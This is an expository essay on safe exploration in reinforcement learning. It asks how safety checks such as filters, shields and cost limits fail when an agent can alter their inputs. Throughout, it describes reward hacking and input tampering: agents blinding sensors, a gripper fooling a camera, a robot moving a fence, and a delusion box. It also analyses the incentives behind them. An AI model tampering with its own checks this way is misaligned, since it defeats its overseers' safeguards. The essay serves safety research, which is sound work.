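# Safe exploration when an agent can alter what its safety checks observe

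## What does it mean for an agent to tamper with its own safety check?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without entering dangerous situations during or after training. Most methods rely on a safety check, a mechanism that uses sensor readings to determine whether a situation or proposed action is safe. The check is only as reliable as those readings, and the machine's actions can sometimes change them.

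Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels between the buildings of a fenced site, and its designers never want it on the busy road just beyond the fence. They might fit a satellite positioning receiver and block any movement that would take the reported position over a boundary line on a stored map. Or they might fit a camera that recognises the fence, and block any movement past it. If the position signal is wrong by thirty metres, the robot can roll into traffic while its reported position stays well inside the line. If a stretch of fence has ended up on the far side of the road, the robot can enter traffic without passing the fence, even though the camera works perfectly. In both cases the check passes while the robot is in danger, but it matters a good deal whether the robot helped cause the wrong signal or the moved fence.

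### Learning by trial and error

The robot's control software learns by reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory course, describes as a loop. At each step, the agent (the system that chooses actions) receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores how good or bad the current situation is. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, and learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the sum of rewards. The delivery robot might earn a point for each parcel it drops off and lose a fraction of a point for each minute it takes.

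The same chapter distinguishes the state of the world from an observation of it. A state is a complete description of the world, including where the robot really stands, where each fence panel is, and what is coming down the road. An observation is a partial description, such as a camera image or a pair of coordinates. Textbooks usually write the policy as *π*(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in state *s*, but OpenAI points out that in practice the agent has no access to the state and acts on the observation. This shorthand does little harm in a textbook, but using it in a safety argument means assuming that the sensors are right.

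An agent that only repeated what had worked so far would never find anything better, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. Two common methods are to pick an action at random every so often and to treat untried actions optimistically. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that neither method tries to avoid disaster. The paper lists five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, and two of them arise together when an agent can tamper with its own safety check. One is safe exploration. An office-cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The other is reward hacking, where an agent finds a solution that formally maximises its objective but defeats the objective's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for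 not seeing any mess might close its eyes.

Amodei and colleagues treated reward hacking and unsafe exploration as separate problems. Reward hacking came from a wrong objective, while unsafe exploration could happen even with a correct one, because the agent still had too little experience. A sensor-based safety check combines the two problems, because the check is itself a measurement and an agent might satisfy it by not looking, as the cleaning robot does to earn its reward.

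Engineers often use hard-coded rules. For example, a robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground can override its policy and spin up its propellers to gain height. The 2016 paper argued that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for anyone to list. Even the helicopter's rule depends on a correct height reading.

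In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei call for safety throughout training, not just at the end. Under one definition they describe, people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never enters an unsafe state. They also want safety breaches recorded in a cost signal separate from reward. If a delivery robot's reward combines deliveries with safety penalties, too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may stop the robot from learning anything. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the robot might drive into traffic forty times before it learns to keep off the road. Safe exploration is still an open problem. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues, who ran their method on real robots, call it a "fundamental challenge" that limits the use of reinforcement learning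 outside simulation.

### From the state of the world to a permitted action

Many methods place a safety filter between the policy and the motors, to block or replace an action before the robot carries it out. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes two positions for a shield, which is one kind of filter. A shield in front of the agent masks the action menu so that only allowed actions remain. A shield behind the agent overwrites an unsafe choice with a safe one. In either position its verdict comes at the end of a chain:

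1. The world is in a true state *s*. The robot stands at one spot and the road begins at another.
2. Sensors turn part of that state into an observation *o*, such as coordinates or an image.
3. Software turns *o* into an estimate *ŝ* of the state, for instance "four metres inside the site".
4. The check applies its rule to *ŝ* and to the proposed action.
5. The motors carry out the action if it passes. If it fails, the filter blocks or replaces it.

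The designers care about the state *s*, but the check uses only the estimate *ŝ*. A "safe" verdict is false if the rule passes *ŝ* when *s* is unsafe or when the action leads from *s* into an unsafe state. Errors can arise when the signal reaches the receiver, when the software infers "inside the site" from "near side of the fence", or when someone writes the rule. The check's code can also change.

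Control engineers know the gap between *s* and *ŝ* well. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that the true state is rarely available. It describes the most common remedy as tightening the rule with an extra term that acts as a safety margin. With this margin, a valid version of one filter with strong guarantees becomes difficult or impossible to find as the estimation error grows. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) warns against treating the perception system's output as ground truth, since safety has to hold for the true state. The error depends strongly on the robots' formation, so their own movements already affect how wrong the estimate is. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) builds its safe region from the latest obstacle detections,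 assumes that the region is cautious enough, and leaves others to certify perception. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the guarantee then holds only if the others have succeeded.

### Four causes of a false "safe" verdict

Random sensor error is the most familiar cause. According to *GPS Accuracy*, a US government information page, a smartphone under open sky typically locates itself to within 4.9 metres, and is less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees, which can block or reflect the satellite signals. A robot two metres outside its permitted boundary can therefore appear to be two metres inside it. Designers can measure such errors beforehand and move the boundary inwards to allow for them.

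An outside attacker can produce a much larger error and choose its direction. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) distinguishes jamming, where a stronger signal drowns out the satellites, from spoofing, where a fake signal misleads the receiver. It cites reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, an eightfold increase from the previous quarter. But the attacker acts for its own purposes, and nothing in the robot's training makes an attack more likely.

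A badly specified rule can give a false verdict even when every sensor works. *GPS Accuracy* notes that in many cases the receiver works fine and the mapping software is at fault. If the site map puts the boundary on the wrong side of the road, the check will work as programmed and still pass a robot that is in traffic. An agent can exploit such a mistake without altering anything. A standard example, retold in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, collecting a high reward while losing every race.

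This section concerns the agent's own influence on what its safety check receives. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that covers messes with material it cannot see through, and a hypothetical game-playing agent that interferes with the sensor that counts its score. In an actual case from 2017, a robotic gripper in training learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

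Sensor errors that an agent influences differ from other sensor errors because learning can select for them. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. Most reinforcement learning methods tolerate a noisy reward because unbiased errors average out. The shower error always raises the reading, so an algorithm that favours high readings will lead the robot back to it. A spot beside a wall where reflections distort the position signal is similar. The agent's first visit is an accident, but it may return because its policy has come to favour the spot. There is therefore no sharp line between accidental errors and those the agent brings about.

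Tampering undermines safety margins most. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward always stays within a fixed distance of the true reward, but noted that all their examples violate this assumption. In their shower example, the observed reward can be perfect when the true reward is zero. A margin around a fence relies on a similar assumption. Five metres is ample for an ordinary receiver, but too small if the signal is wrong by thirty.

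### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

Reward tampering is improper influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. This process usually contains a program that computes the reward and sensors that supply the program with information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program or its output. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. An agent tampers with the inputs if it instead changes the information the program receives. In the paper's example, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear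 to be at its destination, and stops driving.

The same division applies to safety checks. If the delivery robot altered the software that compares its position with the map, it would be tampering with the check itself. Corrupting the position signal or moving the fence would be input tampering, because the software would still work correctly, but on misleading information. The difference matters for testing. A reward function or a check is a program, so engineers can run it on any input they like. Testing how the world produces a sensor reading is much harder, because the inputs are states of the world.

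Moving the fence is input tampering even though no sensor reports anything false. The camera shows a fence, and there is a fence. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent puts a picture in front of the camera and the camera still shows what is in front of it. Both actions change the relation between the reading and the feature of the world that matters for the task. A fence panel matters to the delivery robot's check because it marks the edge of the site, which it no longer does after the move. Input tampering is therefore broader than sensor spoofing, in which a sensor does report something false.

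Tampering is also narrower than gaming. A robot that shifts the fence tampers, while one that drives onto the road where the map is wrong exploits a bad rule. Papers differ in how they use these terms. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses "wireheading" for any manipulation of the measurement process and counts it as a subset of reward hacking. It lists the gripper of 2017 among agents that exploit loopholes in a reward function, although by the picture-in-front-of-the-camera test the gripper seems to have tampered with an input as well. The paper distinguishes wireheading from exploiting loopholes because loopholes call for a better specification, whereas manipulated measurements call for a design in which the agent does not control the signal and cannot gain control of it.

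### Tampering without intent

An agent can tamper with its safety check without planning to. Early in training, the delivery robot moves more or less at random. Eventually it bumps a fence panel and shifts it. The camera-based check now permits a short cut along the road, so the next parcel arrives sooner and the return goes up. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that preceded the higher return more probable, including the bump. After enough repetitions, the robot moves the fence reliably, though its policy does not have to represent the fence as a safety device or the road as a danger. Everitt and colleagues (2021) leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, and they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

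Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated world, *REALab*, to study such cases. Ordinary simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch. REALab stores the reward in physical objects, for example as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own reward. Kumar and colleagues warn that exploration alone can lead to tampering. This is more likely when one high-level action sets off a long series of movements, because a single choice may then result in tampering that looks elaborate. It is also more likely when the agent has to handle parts of the feedback mechanism to do its task, for example if the delivery robot had to open a gate in the fence for every parcel. Kumar and colleagues can measure how far a stored value has drifted from what the system wrote there. But they admit that they have no principled way to tell active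 tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism in working order, so a definition of tampering that required intent would be of little use to them.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train agents on a small grid puzzle in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for solving the puzzle and for relieving three artificial "needs" that built up over time. Some agents had a button that reset the needs at once. Pressing it is input tampering because it changes the numbers used to calculate the reward. Agents solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

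The collapse cannot be explained by agents giving up the puzzle for a higher reward. An episode that never reaches the goal can return at most 0.75, however often the agent presses the button, while the best solving routes returned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. The best strategy is to press the button once or twice and still solve the puzzle, but Metoyer found that the agents' policies had stayed close to random. Where the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than the 14 per cent expected by chance; where the needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19 to 27 per cent. Metoyer supplied the button, and it fed into a reward rather than a safety check, so the experiment does not show an agent discovering how to defeat a safeguard. It does show that a learning agent may not stay with the task even when its designer has proved that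 abandoning the task to tamper would earn less reward.

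## What do safe-exploration methods assume about their sensors?

Most safe-exploration methods belong to one of four families: limits on expected cost, layers that correct individual actions, shields built from a formal model, and methods that start from a region designers know to be safe and gradually enlarge it. Many come with proofs, each of which assumes that the method receives a sufficiently accurate measure of danger, such as a cost, a distance or a label. The accuracy required differs between families.

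### Limits on expected cost

The most common formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions *c*(*s*, *a*), each with a limit *d*. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the problem as finding the policy *π* that will

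maximise *J*(*π*) = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to *C*(*π*) = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*.

E is the average over all random outcomes, and the discount factor *γ* gives later steps less weight. For the delivery robot, *c* could be 1 for each step on the road and 0 for every other step.

The usual way to solve this is to train the agent on the combined score *r* − *λc*, where *λ* is a penalty weight. The algorithm keeps adjusting the weight by the rule *λ* ← *λ* + *α*(*C*(*π*) − *d*), where *α* is a small step size and *λ* never drops below zero. The weight rises when the agent exceeds its cost limit and falls when the agent is under it, so designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

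Ray and colleagues point out that the formalism defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't by itself provide a way to explore without breaking the constraints. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022) studies agents that start with no knowledge of what is dangerous. Such an agent learns which states are unsafe by visiting them, so it can satisfy its limit only on average over the long run. The paper's method, in which a second policy edits the actions of the first, reduced violations to about one in 2,000 steps on simulated tasks.

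All of this depends on the recorded cost. Formally, *c* is a function of the true state, and in the survey's diagram of the learning loop the environment supplies it alongside the reward. That is accurate for a simulator, which can compute the cost from its own record of the state, but on a real robot a program has to compute it from sensor readings. If those readings show the robot on the pavement while it is on the road, the breach goes unrecorded and the recorded cost falls. The update rule then lowers *λ*, which reduces the penalty for every other breach too. Ray and colleagues recommend judging safety during training by the average cost over the whole run, and if that average comes from the same readings, it will also fall.

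Some critics of constrained learning worry instead that designers will write the wrong cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that an algorithm can learn cost functions from human data, as it can learn reward functions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) does this, learning both the cost function and its limit. This may well produce a better rule for judging positions, but it doesn't help if the reported position is wrong.

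### Safety layers

A limit on average cost cannot rule out a single disastrous step. Kushwaha and colleagues call the stricter requirement that cost stay within its limit at every step an "instantaneous constraint", and note that designers often enforce it with a separate filter. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential filter called a safety layer. It sits on top of the policy and works on "safety signals", measurable quantities such as the temperature in a data centre or a vehicle's distance from an obstacle.

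First, a small neural network *g* learns from logged data how each action changes the signal over one time step. If *z*(*s*) is the signal now and *s*′ is the next state, the model is

*z*(*s*′) ≈ *z*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)·*a*.

When the policy proposes an action *a*₀, the layer looks for the nearest action whose predicted signal stays within the limit *d*:

minimise ½‖*a* − *a*₀‖² subject to *z*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)·*a* ≤ *d*.

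If no more than one constraint matters at a time, the answer takes a few lines of code: *a* = *a*₀ − *k g*(*s*). If there is no predicted overshoot, *k* is zero; otherwise, it is the overshoot, *z*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)·*a*₀ − *d*, divided by *g*(*s*)·*g*(*s*). Suppose the delivery robot's measured position is 94 metres, the limit is 95, and the policy proposes to move 3 metres forward. Each metre of movement adds a metre of position, so *g* is 1. The overshoot is 94 + 3 − 95 = 2 metres, so the layer cuts the move to 1 metre.

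Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Over ten training runs per task, agents with the layer never violated a constraint. Agents that received a penalty near the walls violated constraints in a significant share of episodes, at every penalty-zone width tested. This result excludes a preparatory phase of 1,000 episodes of random actions, some of which could end in a violation.

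These experiments tested the prediction model much more than the sensors. In the ball tasks, the researchers added noise to the target's observed position, but the constraints concerned the ball, whose exact position the agent received. Later filters of this kind keep the same structure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes projection onto the nearest safe action as a widely used way to obtain guarantees during both training and deployment. In its general formula, the set of safe actions depends on the current state, which the filter takes as given.

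### A boundary at 100 metres

To see what a safety margin guarantees, suppose the road begins 100 metres from the robot's depot, and the filter permits only moves that leave the measured position at 95 metres or less. Let *p* be the true position, *m* the measured position and *e* = *m* − *p* the error. Assume that the robot moves exactly as far as commanded.

The filter ensures that *m* ≤ 95. Since *p* = *m* − *e*, the true position is at most 95 − *e*. If the error never exceeds 3 metres in either direction, the worst case is *e* = −3, so *p* is at most 98 and the robot always stays at least 2 metres short of the road. This holds for any policy at any stage of training, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its moves.

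Without a limit on the error, the filter guarantees nothing about the robot's true position. If the measured position is 95 metres and the error is −30 metres, the robot is at 125 metres, well past the edge of the road.

The theorem is still true in that case. It guarantees that the robot never passes 98 metres if the error never exceeds 3 metres. The robot at 125 metres does not contradict this, because the error exceeded 3 metres. An engineer who rereads the proof or audits the filter's code will find no mistake in either. To find the problem, the engineer would have to study the receiver and what the robot can do to it.

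*Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework* (2019) presents a search method that provably never breaches its safety threshold, even with noisy measurements. The method's only assumption about the noise is that it never exceeds a limit the designers know in advance.

A limit on sensor error does not cover every kind of input tampering. Suppose a robot's camera measures the distance to a fence to within 3 metres, and the safety filter keeps the measured distance at 5 metres or more. With the fence at the 100-metre mark, the robot cannot pass the 98-metre mark. If the fence moves to 120 metres, the robot can reach 118, although the camera's error has never exceeded 3 metres. The filter keeps the robot on the site only if the fence marks the site's edge, which is no longer true. Designers may never have written that assumption down, since it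 concerns an object outside the robot.

### Shields built from a formal model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a filter from two descriptions. One is a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". The other is an abstraction, a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The construction treats safety as a game:

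1. In each round the environment picks the next observation from those the model allows, and the system then picks an action.
2. The system loses if play ever reaches a state that breaks the specification.
3. An algorithm computes the winning region *W*, the set of game states from which the system can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does.
4. During learning, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the game inside *W*.

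Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Shields are attractive mainly because they account for the later effects of an action. A filter that checked only the present level would act too late to prevent an overflow.

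Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the combination of shield and learner always meets the specification, as long as the abstraction is correct. But the shield receives only a label *f*(*s*), which an "observer function" *f* assigns to the state *s*, and the theorem concerns the sequence of labels and actions. If a tank's gauge reads 10 litres low, it shows 88 litres when the tank holds 98. The shield then permits the valve to open, and within three seconds the inflow could bring the total to 104 litres, more than the tank's capacity, while the sequence of labels still satisfies the specification.

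In this design, a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. So when an observation contradicts that model, the construction counts the game as won for the system and raises no alarm. This convention is sensible for a proof, but the guarantee no longer holds once a sensor behaves in a way the designers did not model.

More recent shields use richer models. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a framework that permits only actions proved safe in a formal model of the physical system. Software can derive the run-time check automatically from that model, which removes many opportunities for programming mistakes. In practice, the check still relies on measured values to connect the model to the physical system.

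### Growing a known safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for cases where designers can't say in advance which options are dangerous but know a few safe ones to start from. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain.

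SafeOpt assumes that every decision *x* has an unknown value *f*(*x*) and that the decision is safe if this value is at least a threshold *h*. Trying *x* yields a noisy measurement of *f*(*x*). A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model of smooth functions, turns the measurements so far into a prediction for every decision, with a range of uncertainty around it. Let ℓₜ(*x*) be the lower end of that range after *t* rounds. The algorithm also uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how fast *f* can change with distance. It then enlarges the safe set *S* by the rule

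*S*ₜ = all *x*′ for which some *x* in *S*ₜ₋₁ satisfies ℓₜ(*x*) − *L*·distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

For instance, if the threshold is 0, the lower estimate at one spot is 6, and the value can fall by at most 2 per metre, then every spot within 3 metres joins the safe set. The algorithm tries only decisions in this set, and picks the most uncertain among those that might enlarge the set or be the best. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, all the decisions it tries are safe, where the designer picks *δ*.

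*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, introduces GoOSE, an add-on for existing algorithms that takes fewer measurements in irrelevant parts of the safe set. The existing algorithm proposes a decision without regard to safety. If GoOSE can't yet certify that the decision is safe, it takes measurements at relevant safe points until it can certify the decision or rule it out. It also requires a safe way back from every place it visits. In simulations of a Mars rover that had to avoid steep slopes, GoOSE needed 30 per cent as many samples as an earlier method to find its first safe path. The paper proves that GoOSE stays safe with probability at least 1 − *δ*, given a safe starting set, a constraint that changes smoothly, and measurement noise without heavy tails.

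These premises can fail without any tampering. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the theoretically valid uncertainty range with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations. Turchetta and colleagues used three in their experiments, and dropped the Lipschitz constant because it is hard to estimate in practice. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts lose the theoretical guarantee, and their numerical experiments show that this can lead to safety violations. Engineers can't simply restore the valid range, because it requires an upper limit on a mathematical measure of the unknown function's complexity, which they currently have no reliable way to obtain. Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, bases safety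 only on a known Lipschitz constant and a known maximum for the noise. Engineers can use physical knowledge to argue for values of both, but the noise maximum is again a limit on measurement error.

### Errors that depend on the agent

In every safety method, the agent is expected to influence its constraint signal. For example, a robot's distance reading should go up when it backs away from the road. However, all four families assume that the agent cannot change the *relation* between the signal and the danger, or cannot change it by more than the designers have allowed for.

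In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer makes this assumption by choosing a fixed cost function *c*(*s*, *a*). In principle, a cost defined on the complete state could stay correct after tampering, but the robot could not compute it from its observations.

SafeOpt's assumption is more explicit, since its theorem requires errors that stay within a fixed bound and average zero given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own choices. Suppose instead that a spot has a true safety value of −1, just below a threshold of 0, and that an earlier action by the agent adds 3 to every reading there. If the remaining random error has a standard deviation of 1, the average of a hundred readings will be close to 2, with a standard error of 0.1. A method that assumes unbiased noise will classify the spot as safe with high confidence, and further readings will increase that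 confidence.

A hard limit on the error is more forgiving because it can hold even when the robot influences the error. If the position error stays within 3 metres whatever the robot does, the robot will never pass 98 metres. Such a limit is hard to establish. Engineers usually measure a sensor's error by driving test routes, which gives the largest error under the behaviour they tried. The proof needs the largest error under any behaviour the agent might learn, including in situations that only the agent would create. Learning changes the agent's behaviour, so a limit that held early in training may not hold later.

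### What recent surveys and benchmarks test

Recent surveys and benchmarks cover faulty signals at length, but mostly faults that come from outside the agent. Kushwaha and colleagues, who revised their survey in April 2026, list reward hacking among related areas and describe reward specification as complementary to safe reinforcement learning. In their driving example, the agent receives sensor observations, while the safety filter enforces a minimum distance as a function of the true state, with no term for the difference between the observations and that state.

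*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does model that difference. The benchmark has more than sixty tasks and includes an "observation-disruptor", a module that alters the true state or reward before passing it to the agent. The alteration can be random noise or the work of an adversary, which in one variant is a large language model that makes up false states. One test of safe-learning methods added mild random noise, averaging zero, to the safety cost that the agent observed. CRPO degraded quickly, while PCRPO held up better.

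The adversary in this benchmark tries to lower the agent's performance, and it must choose its false state from a prescribed set around the true one. An agent that tampers with its own check would instead tend to produce errors that raise its recorded performance, with no prescribed limit on their size. Methods that train against bounded observation errors address the adversary's version of the problem.

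*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, with 17 algorithms and evaluations under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. Its toolbox can disturb observations, actions, the physics of the environment, and the reward or cost. On average the robust methods did better than standard ones, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. Two of the algorithms, RAMU and SPiDR, were designed for both robustness and safety, but they target changes in the environment's physics, not false sensor readings or false costs. Chen and colleagues also found that the disturbance a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it does well, so even a method designed for corrupted cost signals would need testing on them.

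## Why might an agent change what its safety check sees?

Whether a trained agent is likely to change what its safety check observes depends largely on whether the change increases its reward. Everitt and colleagues analysed this question for rewards in a paper on reward tampering, first posted in 2019 and revised in 2021. Their definitions carry over easily to safety checks, but their conclusions need further assumptions, because a safety limit restricts what an agent may do, while a reward is given for what it has done.

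### A definition of input tampering

Everitt and colleagues write the observation at time *t* as

*O*ₜ = *O*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ),

where *S*ₜ is the true state of the world and *Θ*ₜ is a parameter that links the state to the reading. For the delivery robot's satellite receiver, *S* includes the robot's true distance from the depot, and *Θ* can stand for the receiver's error.

Some variation in *Θ* is normal. A camera's view changes whenever the robot turns, for example, and that isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume an intended range for *Θ* and count it as input tampering when the agent's influence takes *Θ* outside it. If the range is −3 to 3 metres, a robot that raises the error from 1 metre to 2 by parking beside a wall has not tampered, but one that brings the error to −30 metres has. Under this definition, the designers decide how wide the range should be.

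Suppose a program computes the robot's reward from a sensor that detects delivered parcels. The robot can earn the reward by delivering the parcel, which changes *S*, or by changing *Θ* so that the sensor registers a delivery while the parcel is still on board.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which things an agent could benefit from influencing. A square in the diagram is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward, and a circle is anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

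In the paper's terms, an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. The diagram must then contain a chain of arrows that runs from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to a reward. For honest work the chain is

*A*₁ → *S*₂ → *O*₂ → *R*₂,

where *A*₁ is the first action and *R*₂ is the reward at the next step. For input tampering it is

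*A*₁ → *Θ*₂ → *O*₂ → *R*₂.

Since the reward depends on the reading, an agent can get the same reward by changing what is being measured or by changing only the reading. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs.

A causal diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one is present, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. Suppose that shifting a fence panel opens a shortcut worth 5 points to a delivery robot. If the robot loses 2 points for the time it spends shifting the panel, it still comes out ahead, but if it loses 7, it ends up worse off. The diagram is the same in both cases. If no chain of arrows led from the robot's actions through the fence to its reward, shifting the panel couldn't be worthwhile, whatever the numbers.

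Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, proved a general result of this kind for diagrams with a single decision. They say an agent has an incentive to intervene on a node if controlling that node would raise the best return the agent can achieve. Their method first deletes any dotted arrow that carries information of no use to the decision. Some choice of probabilities and payoffs creates the incentive if and only if the remaining diagram has a directed path from the node to a reward.

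A finding that an agent has no incentive to change something is only as reliable as the diagram behind it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues warn that a model is often an approximation, and that an agent may find an influence its designers did not expect, such as the moves in Super Mario that run arbitrary code. If an engineer wrongly believes that the fence panels are bolted down, they will draw no arrow from the robot's actions to the fence, and the diagram will show no incentive to move it.

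Proving that an incentive exists requires assumptions about the payoffs. For reward tampering, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that the agent has an action that fixes every later reward at a value higher than any genuine reward. It follows almost directly that taking this action is the best choice, whatever the agent believes about the state of the world.

Reinforcement learning theory places the mechanism that provides reward outside the agent's environment, but a real agent's rewards are stored on a computer in the world where it acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward tampers with this mechanism. The paper considers tampering plausible if the agent is intelligent enough to plan it and able to carry it out. Such results describe the best possible policy,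 which training may never find. Metoyer's puzzle agents, for example, stayed close to random behaviour even though a better mixture of honest work and tampering was available.

### Fake diamonds and the delusion box

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a small grid world. The agent pushes diamonds and rocks by walking into them, and its task is to get diamonds into a goal area. It can see only four squares, above and to the right of it. The reward program has the same limited view and bases the reward on the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area.

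Two squares on the grid alter what the agent sees. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to the agent's view of one nearby square, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, because they stay in view wherever the agent walks. Adding a fifth fake clears them all.

The agent gets the highest observed reward by visiting the diamond square four times, which fills its whole view with fake diamonds, and then walking to the goal area. If all four visible squares lie in the goal area, the program counts four diamonds where there may be none. The observed reward is then at its maximum, but the hidden performance, the score for what the designers wanted, is zero. In the notation above, the pictures on the lens are *Θ*, and their intended number is zero. The real diamond, which has not moved, is part of *S*.

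*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes theoretical agents with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent that can replace any observation with another. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

For an agent that maximises reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the argument takes a few lines. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the box can always report a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most

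*P*·*r̄* + (1 − *P*)·1 = 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*),

even if the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is two-thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent, so an agent that already does well has to be surer of the box before it is certain to use it.

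Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would also use the box: one that seeks observations that satisfy a fixed goal, and one that seeks to predict its next observation correctly. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up. All these agents are idealisations that no computer could run exactly, and Ring and Orseau argued for most of their results informally. Their set-up is useful because it makes tampering effortless, which separates the incentive to tamper from the difficulty of doing so.

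### What an agent loses by corrupting its sensors

Tampering with an observation can also hurt the agent, because it often needs the same observation to choose its next action. Everitt and colleagues point out that this partly offsets the incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward program share sensors. In their diagram, the observation affects the next action, which affects a later reward (*O*ₜ → *A*ₜ → *R*ₜ₊₁), so the agent has a reason to keep the observation informative.

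Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe the two reasons for influencing something as direct control and better information. In their example, a program recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness, using a step counter to estimate the user's activity. More physical activity would improve fitness directly, while a firmware update that made the step counter more accurate would help only by improving the recommendation. Both reasons apply to the delivery robot's position reading. A false position may satisfy the boundary check, but a robot that doesn't know where it is may miss its deliveries. If the false position opens a shortcut worth 5 points and causes missed deliveries worth 8, tampering lowers the robot's total by 3 points.

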